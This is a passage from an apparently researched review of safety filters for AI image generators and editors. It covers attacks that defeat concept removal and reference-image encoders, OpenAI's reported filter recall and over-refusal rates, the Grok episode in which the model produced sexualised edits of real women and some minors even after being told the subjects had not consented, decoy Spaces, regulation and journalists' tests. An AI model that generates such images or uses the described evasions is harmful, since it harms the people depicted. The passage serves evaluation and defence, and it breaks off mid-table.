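Stable Diffusion's own checker flagged those results, so a system using that checker would have blocked them. But Chen and colleagues worry about an ordinary user who downloads a harmless-looking painting, uploads it as a style reference and gets either a sexual picture or a refusal. A filter can't give that user the picture they wanted, and neither could the concept-removal methods in the study, which reduced the sexual content but didn't restore the intended style. The strongest settings of one method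 also stopped ordinary reference images from influencing the output.

Adversarial training teaches the encoder to give nearly the same numbers for a picture and for slightly altered copies of it. When Chen and colleagues put an encoder trained this way into the adapter, sexual images became less common and the pictures again resembled what the user had asked for. The balance between safety and faithfulness was about as good as with ESD, and it varied less than ESD's when the reference image had more influence. However, the new encoder was somewhat less faithful to ordinary uploads, and training against one kind of alteration may not protect against another.

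It also can't help when the upload is openly sexual. In the same experiment, unaltered pictures of that kind led to flagged results at least 95.6 per cent of the time. An encoder that works correctly will represent these pictures accurately, so stopping them takes an input-image check or an output classifier.

### From open models to commercial systems

Commercial companies keep their weights and filters secret, which makes some attacks harder. Weng and colleagues' limited-access tests give an idea of how much this might help. Without the modified model's weights, the attack's success rate fell from 92.9 to 57.3 per cent against ESD but stayed at about 95 per cent against UCE. Secrecy is also incomplete when a company builds on public parts. Chen and colleagues needed only the adapter's openly available encoder, and their altered pictures also worked on two online services.

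Laboratory failure rates are harder to turn into predictions when a system combines several defences. Suppose that, out of 100 harmful requests, concept removal fails on 60 and an output classifier would miss the pictures from 20. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, 12 harmful pictures get through. The number rises to 20 if all the classifier's misses are among those 60, and falls to zero if none are. Testing each defence separately doesn't show how much the failures overlap. The company running the generator can measure the overlap, as OpenAI does when it reports the combined recall of its prompt and image layers.

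Most of these removal experiments also used old models. Weng, Lu and Xiang, each working with colleagues, used Stable Diffusion 1.4, although *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) has extended concept removal to the newer Flux family. People can also alter a model after downloading it. Weng and colleagues cite research in which further training restored removed concepts, and *Erased but Recoverable* notes that most removal studies pay little attention to this.

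A company that relies on concept removal should test its model with uploaded pictures as well as typed names. It has full access to the model, so it can run the same experiments on the version customers use, both with and without the other filters.

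## What developers report about their own filters

The companies that run image generators can test their filters with full access. OpenAI publishes some of its results in system cards, which describe a new model's risks, safeguards and test scores. These results are valuable because they cover the filters customers face, including layers that outsiders can't test on their own. But OpenAI chose the test requests and the automated grader, and its main results don't separate requests with uploaded images from text-only requests.

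### From three layers to a combined check

When OpenAI added image editing to ChatGPT in March 2025, it relied on three layers of safeguards: the chat model's refusals, text and image classifiers that could block the prompt, and checks on the finished picture. The checks on the picture included a reasoning monitor, which is a multimodal model trained to apply OpenAI's content policies.

OpenAI tested the system on three sets of requests: one from external testers, one generated by software, and one of written prompts meant to resemble real use. The table gives percentages, first with only the filters running and then with the chat model's refusals added.

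| Requests | Unsafe results, filters only | Unsafe results, with refusals | Over-refusal, filters only | Over-refusal, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External testers | 4.5 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 14.4 |
| Generated by software | 3.1 | 2.5 | 10.1 | 17.0 |
| Realistic prompts | 7.1 | 6.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Over-refusal almost disappeared on the realistic prompts, probably because harmless requests in the other two sets looked more like attacks. Unsafe results were more common, though, and the chat model's refusals hardly reduced them. Good scores against professional testers therefore don't guarantee good scores on everyday wording. None of the realistic prompts included a picture, and OpenAI combined the results for software-generated conversations with and without uploads.

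By April 2026, when Images 2.0 came out, OpenAI had extended the monitor to check the text and pictures sent to the image tool as well as the finished result. OpenAI blocked generation if any input broke a rule.

The September 2026 card for Images 2.5 added the layer that matters most for uploads, a "combined analysis of input images and prompts" to detect malicious edits. This is conditioning-aware moderation. The more detailed account of the layers changed less. OpenAI now described the monitor as trained to reason about a prompt's intent as well as about policy, but still wrote that generation stops if "any input" violates policy, which could also be true of two separate checks. The card therefore establishes that OpenAI has a combined check, but doesn't explain how it decides what to block or how many bad edits it stops. Measuring its contribution would require testing the same system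 with the check on and off.

Images 2.6 followed on 4 November 2026, so the Images 2.5 figures below describe the previous release. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for Images 2.6 that covers safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance.

### How much two layers catch together

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce pictures that break its rules. An automated grader judged each picture ten times, and the consensus of those judgments determined which pictures were violations. OpenAI then worked out which of those violations each layer would have caught by itself. The "prompt layer" reviews the request, and the "image layer" in these results is the output classifier.

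OpenAI ran the test in standard mode and in thinking mode, where the model reasons and can use tools before it makes a picture. Thinking mode produced so few violations at first that OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
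| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

These counts make it possible to check whether the two layers fail on the same pictures. If their failures were unrelated, the expected number of pictures missed by both would be

expected joint misses = m₁ · m₂ / N

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers that each layer missed and N is the number of violating pictures. In standard mode the image layer missed 87 and the prompt layer 156, so the formula gives 87 × 156 / 685, or about 20. In thinking mode it gives 107 × 242 / 464, or about 56.

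The actual numbers were 27 and 58. The excess of 7 in standard mode suggests that some requests are difficult for both layers, although unrelated layers would produce an excess that large in roughly 1 test in 30. The excess of 2 in thinking mode could easily be chance. Total overlap in standard mode would have left 87 misses, so OpenAI gets most of the benefit it could expect from two unrelated filters. This is good evidence for checking the request even when the output classifier is strong.

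Recall was lower in thinking mode, but the share of all generated pictures that were violating and uncaught was almost the same, at 0.8 per cent compared with 0.9 in standard mode. OpenAI trained the thinking model to turn a bad request into a safe picture, so it produced far fewer violating pictures. Those that remained may have been subtler and harder to catch. *A Safety Report*, an outside evaluation, describes similar behaviour in Google's Nano Banana Pro and reports that it had a safe rate of 52 per cent on a benchmark of text prompts.

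OpenAI reports that 99.1 per cent of the adversarial prompts in standard mode led to a safe output. Most of these outputs were safe before any filtering, because 78 per cent of the pictures broke no rule. If every prompt had produced a violation, filters with the same 96.1 per cent recall would have missed 3.9 per cent of the pictures.

The recall figures also depend on the grader. A violation that the grader misses is not counted among the 685, and the filters may well miss it too if their training is similar to the grader's. Suppose 50 more pictures broke the rules and the grader and the filters missed them all. The combined recall would then be 658 out of 735, or 89.5 per cent. Having outside reviewers grade a sample of pictures would show whether the grader and the filters miss the same violations.

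OpenAI cautions that the results also don't measure the rate of harm in ordinary use. That rate depends on the share of images in real traffic that break the rules before filtering, which OpenAI can estimate but outsiders can't. People make 4 billion images with its tools each week. If 1 in 100,000 of those broke the rules and the filters missed 3.9 per cent of the violations, about 1,600 would get through each week. If 1 in 1,000 broke the rules, about 160,000 would get through.

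### A gain too small to distinguish from chance

OpenAI ran the same set of adversarial prompts through Images 2.0 and the two versions of Images 2.5, called Sunburst and Flare. An unsafe image reached the user for 1.64 per cent of prompts with Images 2.0, 1.41 per cent with Flare and 1.09 per cent with Sunburst. OpenAI found neither reduction from Images 2.0 statistically significant, although Sunburst's rate was a third lower.

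The test it used, McNemar's, suits two systems that have received the same prompts. It sets aside the prompts on which both systems had the same outcome and counts the rest. If b prompts failed only on the old system and c failed only on the new one, with b the larger, then

p = 2 · P(X ≥ b)

where X is the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. By convention, a difference counts as significant when p is below 0.05.

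OpenAI gives percentages without the number of prompts, and even such a large relative drop could be due to chance. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 prompts, the old system would fail on about 16 and Sunburst on 11. If no prompt defeated both, the split would be 16 to 11, and 27 coin tosses come out at least that uneven 44 per cent of the time. If all 11 of Sunburst's failures also defeated the old system, the prompts that defeated only one system would split 5 to 0, which happens by chance 6 per cent of the time. The new system may be safer, but establishing that would take a bigger test.

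The results for single categories are even less reliable. The rate of unsafe pictures in the extremism category fell from 2.56 per cent to zero, but the difference may be a single picture, because 2.56 per cent is one in 39 and the other figures for extremism also fit a set of 39 prompts. In the category for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, the rate rose slightly, from 2.45 per cent to 2.86 per cent for Sunburst and 3.27 per cent for Flare, which could also be due to chance.

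One change was statistically significant. Sunburst turned 77.0 per cent of the adversarial prompts into safe pictures, up from 75.2, and the filters blocked 21.9 per cent, down from 23.1. The new model apparently produced slightly less that the filters needed to block.

Comparing figures from different cards is riskier than comparing figures within one card. Images 2.0 showed unsafe pictures for 0.9 per cent of generations in the April test and 1.64 per cent of prompts in the September test. This increase doesn't by itself prove that the product became almost twice as dangerous, since a harder set of prompts or a stricter grader would also raise the figure. Likewise, a lower figure in a later card wouldn't by itself prove progress.

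OpenAI also reported an over-refusal rate in the 2025 card, but not in the next two, for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5. The combined check could block harmless edits, as it did in the academic experiments, but without that rate its effect on ordinary users remains unknown.

### Uploads inside the totals

OpenAI mentions "image-based requests" only once in its results for Images 2.5, in a footnote on the category "Other". The category also includes religious figures, satire, compromising depictions of real people and attempts to trick the model. Its rate of unsafe pictures fell from 2.08 per cent to 1.64 per cent for Sunburst and 1.53 per cent for Flare. Because these rates cover the whole category, readers can't tell how the rate changed for image-based requests.

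The Images 2.0 counts allow a rough estimate of how many more violating pictures the filters would miss if the user's picture supplied the whole harmful request and the prompt layer caught nothing. With only the image layer working, misses would rise from 27 to 87 of the 685 violating pictures (12.7 per cent) in standard mode, and from 58 to 107 of 464 (23.1 per cent) in thinking mode.

The true figures could be lower because the monitor also checks uploads, or higher because the calculation assumes that the image layer detects a harmful edit, such as an altered receipt, as easily as a harmful picture made from text.

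This uncertainty helps reconcile OpenAI's figures with the far worse results that outside researchers obtained. In one case, GPT Image 2 turned 62 per cent of divided requests into seriously harmful pictures. OpenAI spread its prompts over all its policy areas, while those researchers concentrated on harmful edits and the ways a picture can conceal them, so a system can do well on OpenAI's test and badly on theirs. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty by reporting its existing measures separately for requests with and without an upload, as its 2025 test set already included both kinds.

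### Refusing whole classes of picture

A company can refuse certain uploads instead of judging each edit. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a broad version of this approach for a video generator. At launch, OpenAI restricted all video uploads and any upload that showed a photorealistic person. It also blocked generated videos of real people unless they had consented through cameo, a feature that lets users control how others may use their likeness.

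With this rule, the system doesn't have to determine whether the person shown has consented, because cameo collects consent beforehand. But the rule also blocks harmless uses, such as a grandmother animating a family photograph, and it doesn't cover pictures without people, such as receipts and hateful symbols.

A ban on editing photographs of certain people still needs a classifier, but spotting a person in a photograph is easier than judging what someone wants to do with it. In 2025, OpenAI reported testing a classifier to enforce ChatGPT's ban on editing realistic pictures of children. The test used nearly 4,000 pictures, of which 1,113 were realistic pictures of children. The classifier recognised 97 per cent of those and missed about 33. Its precision was 80 per cent, so about 270 of the roughly 1,350 pictures it flagged were not realistic pictures of children.

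OpenAI had tuned the classifier to label doubtful cases as children. It correctly labelled only 78 per cent of the 919 realistic pictures of adults, so a young-looking woman might have been unable to edit her own portrait. Recall was 99 per cent and precision 90.5 per cent for detecting a realistic person of any age, which is closer to what the Sora rule requires.

OpenAI also tested Sora 2's output filters. It generated the test videos with a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the usual refusals, so the results reflect only the filters. Each percentage below is 100% minus the published score.

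| Category | Unsafe videos missed | Harmless videos blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Self-harm | 0.3 | 5.4 |
| Violence and gore | 4.9 | 3.0 |
| Political persuasion | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2 | 0.9 |

Reporting both missed harmful videos and wrongly blocked harmless ones shows trade-offs that recall alone would hide. The self-harm filter, for example, missed almost nothing but blocked more harmless videos than any other filter. These scores cover only finished videos. Restricting uploads is sound in principle, but OpenAI published no comparable figure for how reliably the system rejected forbidden ones.

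### Safeguards without success rates

Other developers' documents describe measures that are harder to evaluate. Microsoft's *MAI Image 2.6 Model Card* warns that image models can be assumed to produce harmful pictures despite data filtering and classifiers, and lists impersonating real people as a use outside the model's scope. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* says the company, which makes video generators, uses matching against known material, classifiers and language models to keep sexual content out of its training data. Black Forest Labs built refusals of abusive material into the weights of its FLUX.1 Kontext editor. Knowing that a company takes such steps is useful, but customers need measured rates to compare them with another company's.

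Developers who build products on someone else's model often have to add their own filters. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a free tool for this that accepts text and pictures. The tool returns a score for each category of harm and, where relevant, shows whether the text or the picture triggered it. This helps developers find a violent photograph or a threatening sentence, but it is less suited to finding harm that depends on how a picture is edited.

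### A classifier for child sexual abuse material

The most detailed recent disclosure is a model card that OpenAI (2026) published on 16 November 2026 for a single classifier, which detects child sexual abuse material. The classifier complements matching against known illegal pictures by estimating whether a new picture is abusive, and also indicates whether the picture may be AI-made.

OpenAI offers the classifier free to organisations that apply and are approved. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), these organisations must be able to review flagged pictures and report them to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Human review matters because a flag is only an estimate, and a mistaken one could lead to a serious accusation.

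OpenAI estimated from a test on user-uploaded pictures that the new classifier would flag 48 per cent fewer pictures than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If the old tool flagged 1,000 pictures, 100 of them abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100. The share of correct flags would rise from 10 to about 19 per cent, which fits OpenAI's statement that pictures the new tool flagged were about twice as likely to contain abuse. Reviewers would see far fewer innocent family photographs. The comparison doesn't measure how many abusive pictures both tools miss.

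Early users of the classifier also reported figures. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image and video models, confirmed 72 per cent of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. The video company invideo AI said that one flagged case in four led to a ban. These figures measure different things, since fal counted only the most confident flags and a company may have reasons not to ban someone even when a flag is right. SafetyKit, a moderation firm, found that the classifier detected 90 per cent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

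The averages hide a large racial disparity. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal caught about 61.3 per cent of the abusive pictures tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 per cent for the other racial groups reported. It therefore missed 38.7 per cent of the pictures tagged as showing Black children, two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups. If the test pictures resemble real cases, a system that relies on this classifier will protect Black children much less than others. The cause is still unclear, and Rodriguez and colleagues argue that OpenAI should investigate it and show that the classifier has improved.

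An editing system can run the classifier on both the upload and the finished picture. Like any check on a single picture, though, the classifier has nothing to flag in an ordinary school photograph, even if someone intends to turn it into abuse material.

Because OpenAI disclosed the disparity, its classifier could look worse than rivals whose error rates are secret. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* reports that there are fewer than five commercial classifiers for previously unseen abuse material, and that platforms most often name Thorn's and Google's. Rodriguez and colleagues write that the other developers publish no model cards, so it is impossible to know whether their classifiers protect Black children any better.

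## What people asked for and what deployed systems produced

OpenAI wrote or collected the requests in its own tests, so its results can't show what people ask for outside of tests. Outsiders can rarely observe that, but in 2026 they could in two cases. xAI's chatbot Grok posted its pictures publicly on the social network X, where researchers could count them. The European watchdog AI Forensics set up its own image-editing tools and recorded what visitors asked for.

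### The Grok episode

xAI introduced image editing on X in December 2025. Anyone can mention Grok's public account in a reply and ask it to alter a picture in the thread, and the result appears there publicly. This let someone create and publish a fake intimate picture of a real person with a single reply. Previously, as Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, people had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the picture in private and then publish it somewhere else.

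Users increasingly asked the account to undress people during December, according to the timeline in AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026). Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. In their New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that the account had posted 311,762 pictures in the previous nine days. It posted more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December. Many were sexualised versions of real photographs of women, and some showed children.

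The Decoder's *Grok's image editing tool generated sexualized images of children* reports that, after a user discovered such pictures, xAI acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and said it was urgently fixing them. On 8 or 9 January (accounts differ), X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. This affected who could request pictures more than which pictures they could get. AI Forensics found that verified users requested 22 per cent of the pictures before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

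X announced restrictions on the edits themselves on 14 January. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports that X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, even for subscribers. X also blocked users from generating such pictures in places where they are illegal. The editing restriction covers a whole class of pictures, as did OpenAI's early ban on editing realistic pictures of children.

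The restrictions applied only to X. AI Forensics reported on 20 January that Grok's own website and app still produced much more explicit material. Later tests also showed gaps in the restrictions on X.

### How many pictures, and of what

For *Grok Unleashed*, AI Forensics' first report on the episode, Bouchaud (2026) collected about 20,000 pictures that the Grok account generated between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting them by subject. A Google vision model classified them, and a manual check of 100 pictures confirmed the main proportions. Fifty-three per cent of the pictures showed someone in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81 per cent of the people dressed this way appeared to be women.

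News outlets also reported that 2 per cent of the pictures showed minors, but that figure covers anyone who appeared to be 18 or younger, in any clothing. Bouchaud examined those pictures by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal attire, about 0.15 per cent of the sample. Even that small share is a serious failure, because a system should produce no such pictures.

Three other analyses estimated how fast the pictures appeared. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, tracked the account for 24 hours, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported her count. The New York Times used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to classify them as sexual or not, and reporters checked a selection. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, drew a random sample and scaled up the result.

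| Analysis | Period | Pictures examined | What counted | Share | Pictures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% | No estimate |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | One day's posts | Sexually suggestive or undressed | Not reported | 6,700 |
| The New York Times | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 | Sexualised women | 41% | 8,300 |
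| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 11 days from 29 December | 20,000 | Sexualised men, women and children | 65% | 11,400 |

The last two hourly rates come from dividing the estimated totals, 1.8 million and 3 million, by the length of each period. The Times's total is smaller partly because it includes only pictures of women. According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, almost 2 million of the Center's 3 million pictures showed women. That is about 43 per cent of the 4.6 million pictures in its period, close to the Times's 41 per cent. The two teams used different methods, so their similar results for women make both estimates more credible.

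Chance accounts for little of the uncertainty. For a random sample of n pictures in which a share p is sexualised, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

margin = 1.96 · √(p · (1 − p) / n)

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center classed 12,995 of the 20,000 pictures in its sample as sexualised. The margin of error on that share is 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 pictures either side of the estimated 3 million. The Center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised pictures of children is less precise because it is based on only 101 pictures in the sample. Sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

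The Center's definition of "sexualised" matters much more. It counted any picture that showed someone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's picture of himself in a bikini would count. According to Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*, the Center also did not assess whether people had consented to the edits. The 3 million is therefore an estimate of sexualised pictures, and the number that were non-consensual intimate imagery is unknown.

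Indirect evidence suggests that consent was often missing. In a separate collection of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, Bouchaud found that 95.3 per cent were replies, and in 97.5 per cent of those replies the user had not written the original post. However, these percentages cover all the posts, including requests to check a fact, and only about a quarter of the posts asked for a picture.

### The account after the restrictions

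By 13 and 14 January, the share of pictures showing people in minimal attire had fallen from around half to below 10 per cent. AI Forensics took this as a sign that X had added some safeguards, which is likely. But the new payment rule had also changed who was using the tool, and some users may have lost interest. The share had already fallen when X announced the measures on 14 January, so either X had introduced them earlier or something else caused much of the change.

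Fontana and colleagues studied a later period, from 19 February to 27 March. They used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times each day and collected just over 2 million conversations. Grok generated pictures in 51,477 of them, and the pictures from 50,041 were still available. A vision-language model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have requested and received intimate imagery of a real person. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526 of these, or 3.05 per cent of the conversations with available pictures.

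In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Leaving those out lowers the rate to 2.94 per cent. Fontana and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of a request is only a rough guide to consent, because a user can pretend to be someone else or ask on a friend's behalf.

Without human review, the estimate would have been much higher, at 5.3 per cent, because the model was wrong about more than four in ten of the conversations it flagged. The January estimates relied on AI models with much lighter checking. Those models had an easier task, since recognising a bikini takes less judgement than deciding whether a picture shows a real person and what the user wanted, but the totals could still include many mistakes.

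The 53 and 10 per cent figures count clothing, while the 3 per cent figure counts confirmed requests for intimate pictures of real people, so the three can't be read as a steady decline. Fontana and colleagues have no comparable data from before the restrictions, so they can't tell whether abuse rose or fell. They do establish that it continued throughout the five weeks, after X had announced measures to prevent it.

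None of these percentages is a bypass rate either, because calculating one requires the number of harmful requests the system refused, and the samples contain only pictures it produced. Suppose Grok produced 1,500 intimate pictures in a given period. The bypass rate would be 75 per cent if it also refused 500 such requests and 3 per cent if it refused 48,500, and the published samples are consistent with both rates.

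The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, and the nine most active accounted for 20.3 per cent of the cases, or about 34 each. Suspending persistent offenders could therefore remove a substantial share of the abuse, although some would open new accounts.

Most cases (85.9 per cent) targeted one person, and 80.9 per cent of the targets appeared to be women. The researchers' model classed 22.7 per cent of targets as private individuals, but in a test it assigned the correct public role only 52 per cent of the time. A filter that recognises only celebrities would miss many victims, though the exact share is uncertain.

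### Editing tools on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main platform for sharing open AI models. It also hosts Spaces, small apps that let visitors try a model in a web browser, usually for free. Its rules prohibit sexual content made without explicit consent. In *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) investigated in three steps how Spaces work in practice.

The researchers first collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories on 25 June 2026, and used a language model to review the source code of those that produced pictures or video. Only 3 per cent had any check on the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. Most of the Spaces with a check used Stable Diffusion's old safety checker. Some Spaces may send requests to an outside service with its own filters, which the code review would not have detected.

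Missing filters would matter less if the models themselves could not produce such pictures, so Bouchaud and Semenzin tested the nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a plain request to undress that person. Seven produced such a picture. The researchers used the same undisguised wording each time, so the result shows how little effort a user needs. It is weaker evidence about the other two models, which might produce such a picture with different wording.

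In the last step, the researchers published their own image-editing Spaces as decoys. Visitors could upload a picture and type a request, but the Space always returned an error message instead of an image. It recorded the request but no information about the visitor's account or device. In a week, the decoys logged 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. Another AI model classified them, and the researchers checked some of its answers.

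| Type of request | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 73% of all requests | 789 |
| Undressing or sexualising a person in the uploaded picture | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Targeting a minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |

Women were the targets in 95 per cent of requests to undress or sexualise someone. Only 3.6 per cent of requests involved a recognisable person, so most of the people shown were not celebrities. The researchers couldn't always tell whether an uploaded picture was AI-made, so some of the people shown may not have been real.

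Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73 per cent a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces as sexual, and openly sexual ones would presumably attract more such requests. But the true share could also be lower. The decoys always failed, so some visitors may have reworded their requests and tried again. The researchers removed duplicates but could not tell whether different requests came from the same person, because they had deliberately collected no data that would link them. If nine people had each sent 30 versions of a request, they would account for a quarter of the total.

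People also choose which tool to use. Suppose 100,000 people want to edit a picture, and 1,000 of them want a sexual edit. The large commercial products refuse sexual edits, so half of those 1,000 try a Space instead. The other 99,000 can use ChatGPT or Gemini, and only 1 in 500 of them tries a Space. Of the roughly 700 people who try a Space, 72 per cent want sexual edits, compared with 1 per cent of the original 100,000. The 73 per cent is therefore useful evidence about unfiltered free tools, but it cannot be applied to the billions of pictures that people make with mainstream products.

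A 5 August update to AI Forensics' project page, *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), describes a prototype that automatically tests whether an app can generate non-consensual intimate imagery. AI Forensics ran it on Hugging Face Spaces and identified some that could. A hosting platform could run such a test whenever someone publishes a Space. Since seven of the nine leading models would probably fail, the platform would have to decide whether to remove popular general-purpose editors or require their creators to add a filter.

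### Plain requests and missing safeguards

Most people in these two cases had no need to hide their requests. In some benchmarks, researchers hide a harmful request in a picture because a commercial filter might refuse it in writing, but AI Forensics concluded that simple, direct requests worked on Grok in December. Bouchaud also found Nazi and Islamic State propaganda among the pictures, some of it made in response to requests so explicit that even a basic text filter should have caught them. On Hugging Face, almost none of the Spaces had a filter.

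The uploaded picture was still essential because it supplied the person's likeness. But these cases are poor evidence of how often people use pictures to get around text filters. They mainly show what happens when a company releases a capable editor without ordinary safeguards, which is easier to fix. Two long-established tools, a text filter and an output classifier, could have stopped many of the openly sexual requests.

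The requests that succeeded after Grok's restrictions look harder to stop. Fontana and colleagues found that many were for small changes to clothing, pose or setting that could seem innocent on their own. More than a quarter involved a particular costume, which users typically supplied as a second picture. A clothing shop might make much the same request for a photograph of its own model. These edit-dependent harms in real use support the researchers' recommendation that platforms check the whole conversation, including every picture, before publishing a result.

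Some users did try to evade Grok's safeguards. Fontana and colleagues cite an audit of 43 incidents in which Grok-made pictures sexualised specific people. The audit identified words that users substituted to get past the safeguards, but it is too small to show how common this was.

X could answer many of the remaining questions from its records, which would include refused requests and repeat attempts. It declined to give Fontana and colleagues access to data under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by the organisation AlgorithmWatch into sexual images on the platform.

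### What regulators have found and now require

The Digital Services Act requires X to assess and reduce the risks its service creates. The European Commission began investigating X over Grok in early 2026. It had not announced an outcome by 3 December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) called on it to enforce the law. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, although it was part of the platform. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a low risk. She also cited press reports of internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. Her findings are an academic's analysis and are not legally binding.

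Ofcom, the British regulator, opened its own investigation on 12 January and published an update in October (Ofcom, 2026). Britain also passed a law against the tools themselves. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes an offence of making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool that can generate purported intimate images of a person. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). Some of its provisions were still not in force in August. In October, the Home Office issued guidance for police on the new offences, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026). The factsheet refers to "nudification" tools, but many general-purpose editors can also generate such images, so the law's effect on them will depend on how courts and prosecutors interpret it.

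The EU's ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies may not put an AI system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against creating non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). Violations can cost up to €35 million or 7 per cent of annual turnover. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the ban until 8 January 2027 (Techkoll, *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag*, 2026). The final version could clarify whether a text filter is enough or whether an image editor must also check uploads and finished pictures.

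A duty to add safeguards can influence companies that want to stay in the European market. It is less likely to influence people who build undressing tools on purpose, since a working filter would defeat the purpose of their product. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, the day after the ban began.

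## Tests of public products by journalists, watchdogs and academics

During 2026, journalists, watchdogs and academics sent harmful requests to products that anyone can use. They could see how many requests were refused, which the pictures that Grok posted on X could not show. Their results reflect the filters that customers face, but the samples are small and most of the tests cover only one kind of harm.

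### Reuters' two rounds with Grok

For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested Grok after X announced its restrictions on 14 January. The six men and three women, based in the US and Britain, uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They gave Grok invented stories in which the person pictured was a friend, a colleague or a stranger who had not agreed to the edit.

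Grok produced sexualised pictures for 45 of 55 requests (82 per cent) between 14 and 16 January, and for 29 of 43 (67 per cent) on 27 and 28 January, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed the model or its policy between the two rounds. Even with no change, chance would produce a gap that wide in about one comparison in ten, so the second round is weak evidence of improvement.

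Reuters counted the sexualised pictures it obtained, so its figure is closer to a high-risk ratio than to a bypass rate. Grok refused only some of the other 24 requests, replying just seven times that a request was inappropriate. In other cases it gave no answer, returned a generic error or drew somebody else, apparently an invented person.

In 31 of the first 45 successes, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. Such warnings clearly didn't stop it reliably, but their effect can't be judged without knowing how many of the failed requests also included one. If 38 of the 55 requests included a warning, the success rate was 82 per cent both with and without one. If 41 did, the rate was 76 per cent with a warning and 100 per cent without.

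A check on an uploaded portrait normally cannot determine whether the person has consented. In these tests, however, the reporters typed that the person had not, and Grok made the pictures anyway. The uploaded image therefore did not hide the meaning of the request from a text filter.

OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined every request when Reuters tried the same or nearly the same wording on them. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of attempts. Declining all 98 requests would be hard to reconcile with a true failure rate above 3 per cent, while declining 10 out of 10 would be compatible with rates up to 26 per cent. The requests were also easy to recognise as abusive, so the rivals might do worse when a user doesn't mention consent.

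The choice of subjects may have raised Grok's rate. Six of the nine reporters were men, whereas about four in five targets in Fontana and colleagues' later sample appeared to be women. According to TechSpot (2026), the technology site The Verge found that Grok still put men in bikinis after the restrictions. If X had aimed its filter mainly at pictures of women, a test with mostly male subjects would overstate how often the filter failed for women. But The Verge also obtained sexualised edits of women, so the filter sometimes failed for them too.

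### Public account, app and website

Part of the confusion about Grok in January came from testers using different versions of it. X restricted some and left others alone.

| Where people used Grok | First restriction, early January | Second restriction, 14 January | Findings in mid-January |
|---|---|---|---|
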